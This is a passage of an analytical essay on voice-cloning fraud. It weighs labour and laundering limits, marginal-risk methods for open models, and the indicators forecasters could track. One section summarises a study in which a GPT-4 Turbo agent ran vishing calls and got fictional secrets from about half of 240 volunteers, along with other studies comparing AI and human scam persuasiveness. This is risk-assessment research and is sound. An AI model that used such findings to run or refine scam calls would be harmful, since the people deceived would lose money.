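Huber's talk also supports a different explanation, that labour and money laundering limit fraud. He stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam. Many of those workers are trafficked people in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar who face punishment for missing daily targets. Human time still seems to matter in phone scams. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* describes bots that held 2.5 million fake conversations with scammers, an average of about three and a half minutes each. That lost time would matter little to the scammers if software did their talking. Laundering is also a specialised business, judging by Hazan's alleged boasts in the Manhattan case.

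If fraud is limited by available labour and the ability to launder money, it should grow fastest where a convincing voice matters least. Losses to scammers posing as officials or technical support did grow much faster than losses to business email compromise (BEC), although other causes could explain that too.

The figures may also be too poor to decide between these explanations. The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI only in 2025, and nobody counts cloned calls. BEC losses also vary so much from year to year that a large rise in cloned-voice fraud could go unnoticed.

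For fraud against firms, the limit on labour and laundering is the most convincing explanation, because fraudsters could already get recordings of executives years before 2023. For fraud against families, a delayed increase is plausible. The 2025 rise could be the start of it, but one year's figure is not enough to tell a trend from better reporting.

### What cloning adds to existing fraud

A developer deciding whether to release a voice cloner needs to know how much fraud it would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk. They define it as the extra risk from openly released models compared with closed models, older technology or another reference point. Their method has six steps:

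1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk.
5. Judge how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published analyses, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. In their 2019 analysis of voice-cloning scams, Ovadya and Whittlestone clearly identified the threat and their own assumptions. But they wrote little about how much harm such scams were already doing, and hardly compared open models with closed ones or other tools.

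The gain from cloning depends on what the invented gang could earn without it. Suppose the gang can also call without a clone, and that 20% of people then believe the caller, compared with 40% when it uses one. With staff for 2,000 calls, the gang earns $160,000 a month without cloning and $320,000 with a three-second cloner, a gain of $160,000. If couriers can handle only 50 payments, it earns $200,000 with cloning, a gain of only $40,000.

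Critics of marginal risk worry that developers will choose a convenient comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines that AI companies use, including human performance, competitors' models and the company's own previous model. In the example, a developer who releases a one-second cloner after someone else's three-second cloner can truthfully report that its model adds no fraud, even though cloning as a whole has doubled the gang's income. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls judging each open model against the previous one a "slippery slope".

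Marginal risk is still the right idea for fraud, because the same scams existed before cloning, but the comparison should include a baseline with no cloning and be measured in money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute increases over percentages, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Reported losses to family emergency scams almost doubled in 2025, an increase of more than $2 million, while a 1% rise in losses to business email compromise would be $30 million.

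A model's marginal risk can also change after its release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm people could do with the model later. For example, a free voice cloner may add little risk while commercial services have weak checks, but much more once those services tighten their checks.

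*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates a baseline probability for each step of a scenario without AI, using historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates what AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to five scenarios, including one that involves business email compromise. For cloned voices, past cases of boss fraud could supply much of the baseline, but nobody has measured on real calls how much a clone raises the share of people who believe the caller.

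### Software that holds the whole conversation

If an AI agent could run a whole scam call, the number of calls a gang could make would no longer be limited by its staff. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built such an agent and tested it on 240 volunteers who played employees of a fictional company. The agent got sensitive information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among volunteers given no warning and 33% among those given the strongest one. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, and 68% of the volunteers found the conversation realistic. The agent spoke in stock voices, so it needed no reference audio.

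These percentages would be too high for real fraud, because the secrets were fictional and the volunteers lost nothing by revealing them. But the agent used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. *Can You Tell It's AI?* points out that studies of this kind also measure whether the attack works but not how people judge the voice.

Other experiments compared software with people:

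| Study | Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ScamAgents* (2025) | Persuasiveness of scam-call transcripts, rated out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) | Share of participants who complied with a request in a simulated romance scam | 46% | 18% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) | Increase in the share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | 6.6 points |

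The people in the first row were real scam callers, and the five raters read only transcripts. The people in the last row were professional canvassers, who persuade strangers for a living, and the software outperformed them. That experiment used typed conversation and an honest request for a small amount of money, conditions very different from those of a frightened parent deciding whether to send $5,000.

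*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by over 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A voice that more people believe might therefore not bring in proportionally more payments, so belief (b) and payment (p) need separate estimates.

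In the invented example, agents would let the gang call all 6,000 families with usable audio. It would earn $960,000 a month if it could collect from 240 of them, but with couriers for only 50 payments, it would still earn $200,000. Agents would make collection the main limit on family scams. Gangs might also use agents mainly to pose as officials or technical support, which requires no one's recording. Agents would not defeat a call-back either.

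### What a better forecast would track

The length of recording needed to clone a voice predicted who could become a target, but it has predicted losses poorly. Forecasts would be better if they tracked the factors that can still limit the fraud.

The price to watch is that of a complete attempt, including finding the family and holding the conversation. An attempt is worth making when

b × p × m × k > cost

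Cloning a voice already costs so little that a further fall in price would hardly change this comparison, but replacing human callers with cheaper AI agents could. To use invented figures again, if an attempt costs $20 with a human caller and $1 with an agent, a family that would bring in $5 on average becomes worth calling. Goldstein and Sattar cite estimates that the cost of running large AI models could fall by more than 90% between 2025 and the end of the decade.

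Live use means how often a clone answers questions in real time. Prepared clips work for a sob or a short order from the boss, but a clone that can talk freely could fool people who test the caller with questions. Recordings from call centres and from firms that log their calls could show forecasters whether such live calls are becoming common, without relying on victims' memories.

Criminals' use of voice cloning is harder to observe. Advertised features are weak evidence, because a program like Editone may include cloning that its users never switch on. Seized computers and cloning services' records of banned accounts would be better evidence, and prosecutors could state in each case whether they had found cloned audio. Forecasters could then estimate how many fraud attempts use a cloned voice.

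Cash-out capacity is how much stolen money gangs can collect and launder in a given time. The best measure of it would be the commission launderers charge. If that commission rises as cloned calls multiply, cash-out capacity is limiting the fraud, and better voice clones will mostly enrich launderers. If it falls while cheap agents make more calls, losses could rise quickly even if the recording needed for a clone gets no shorter.
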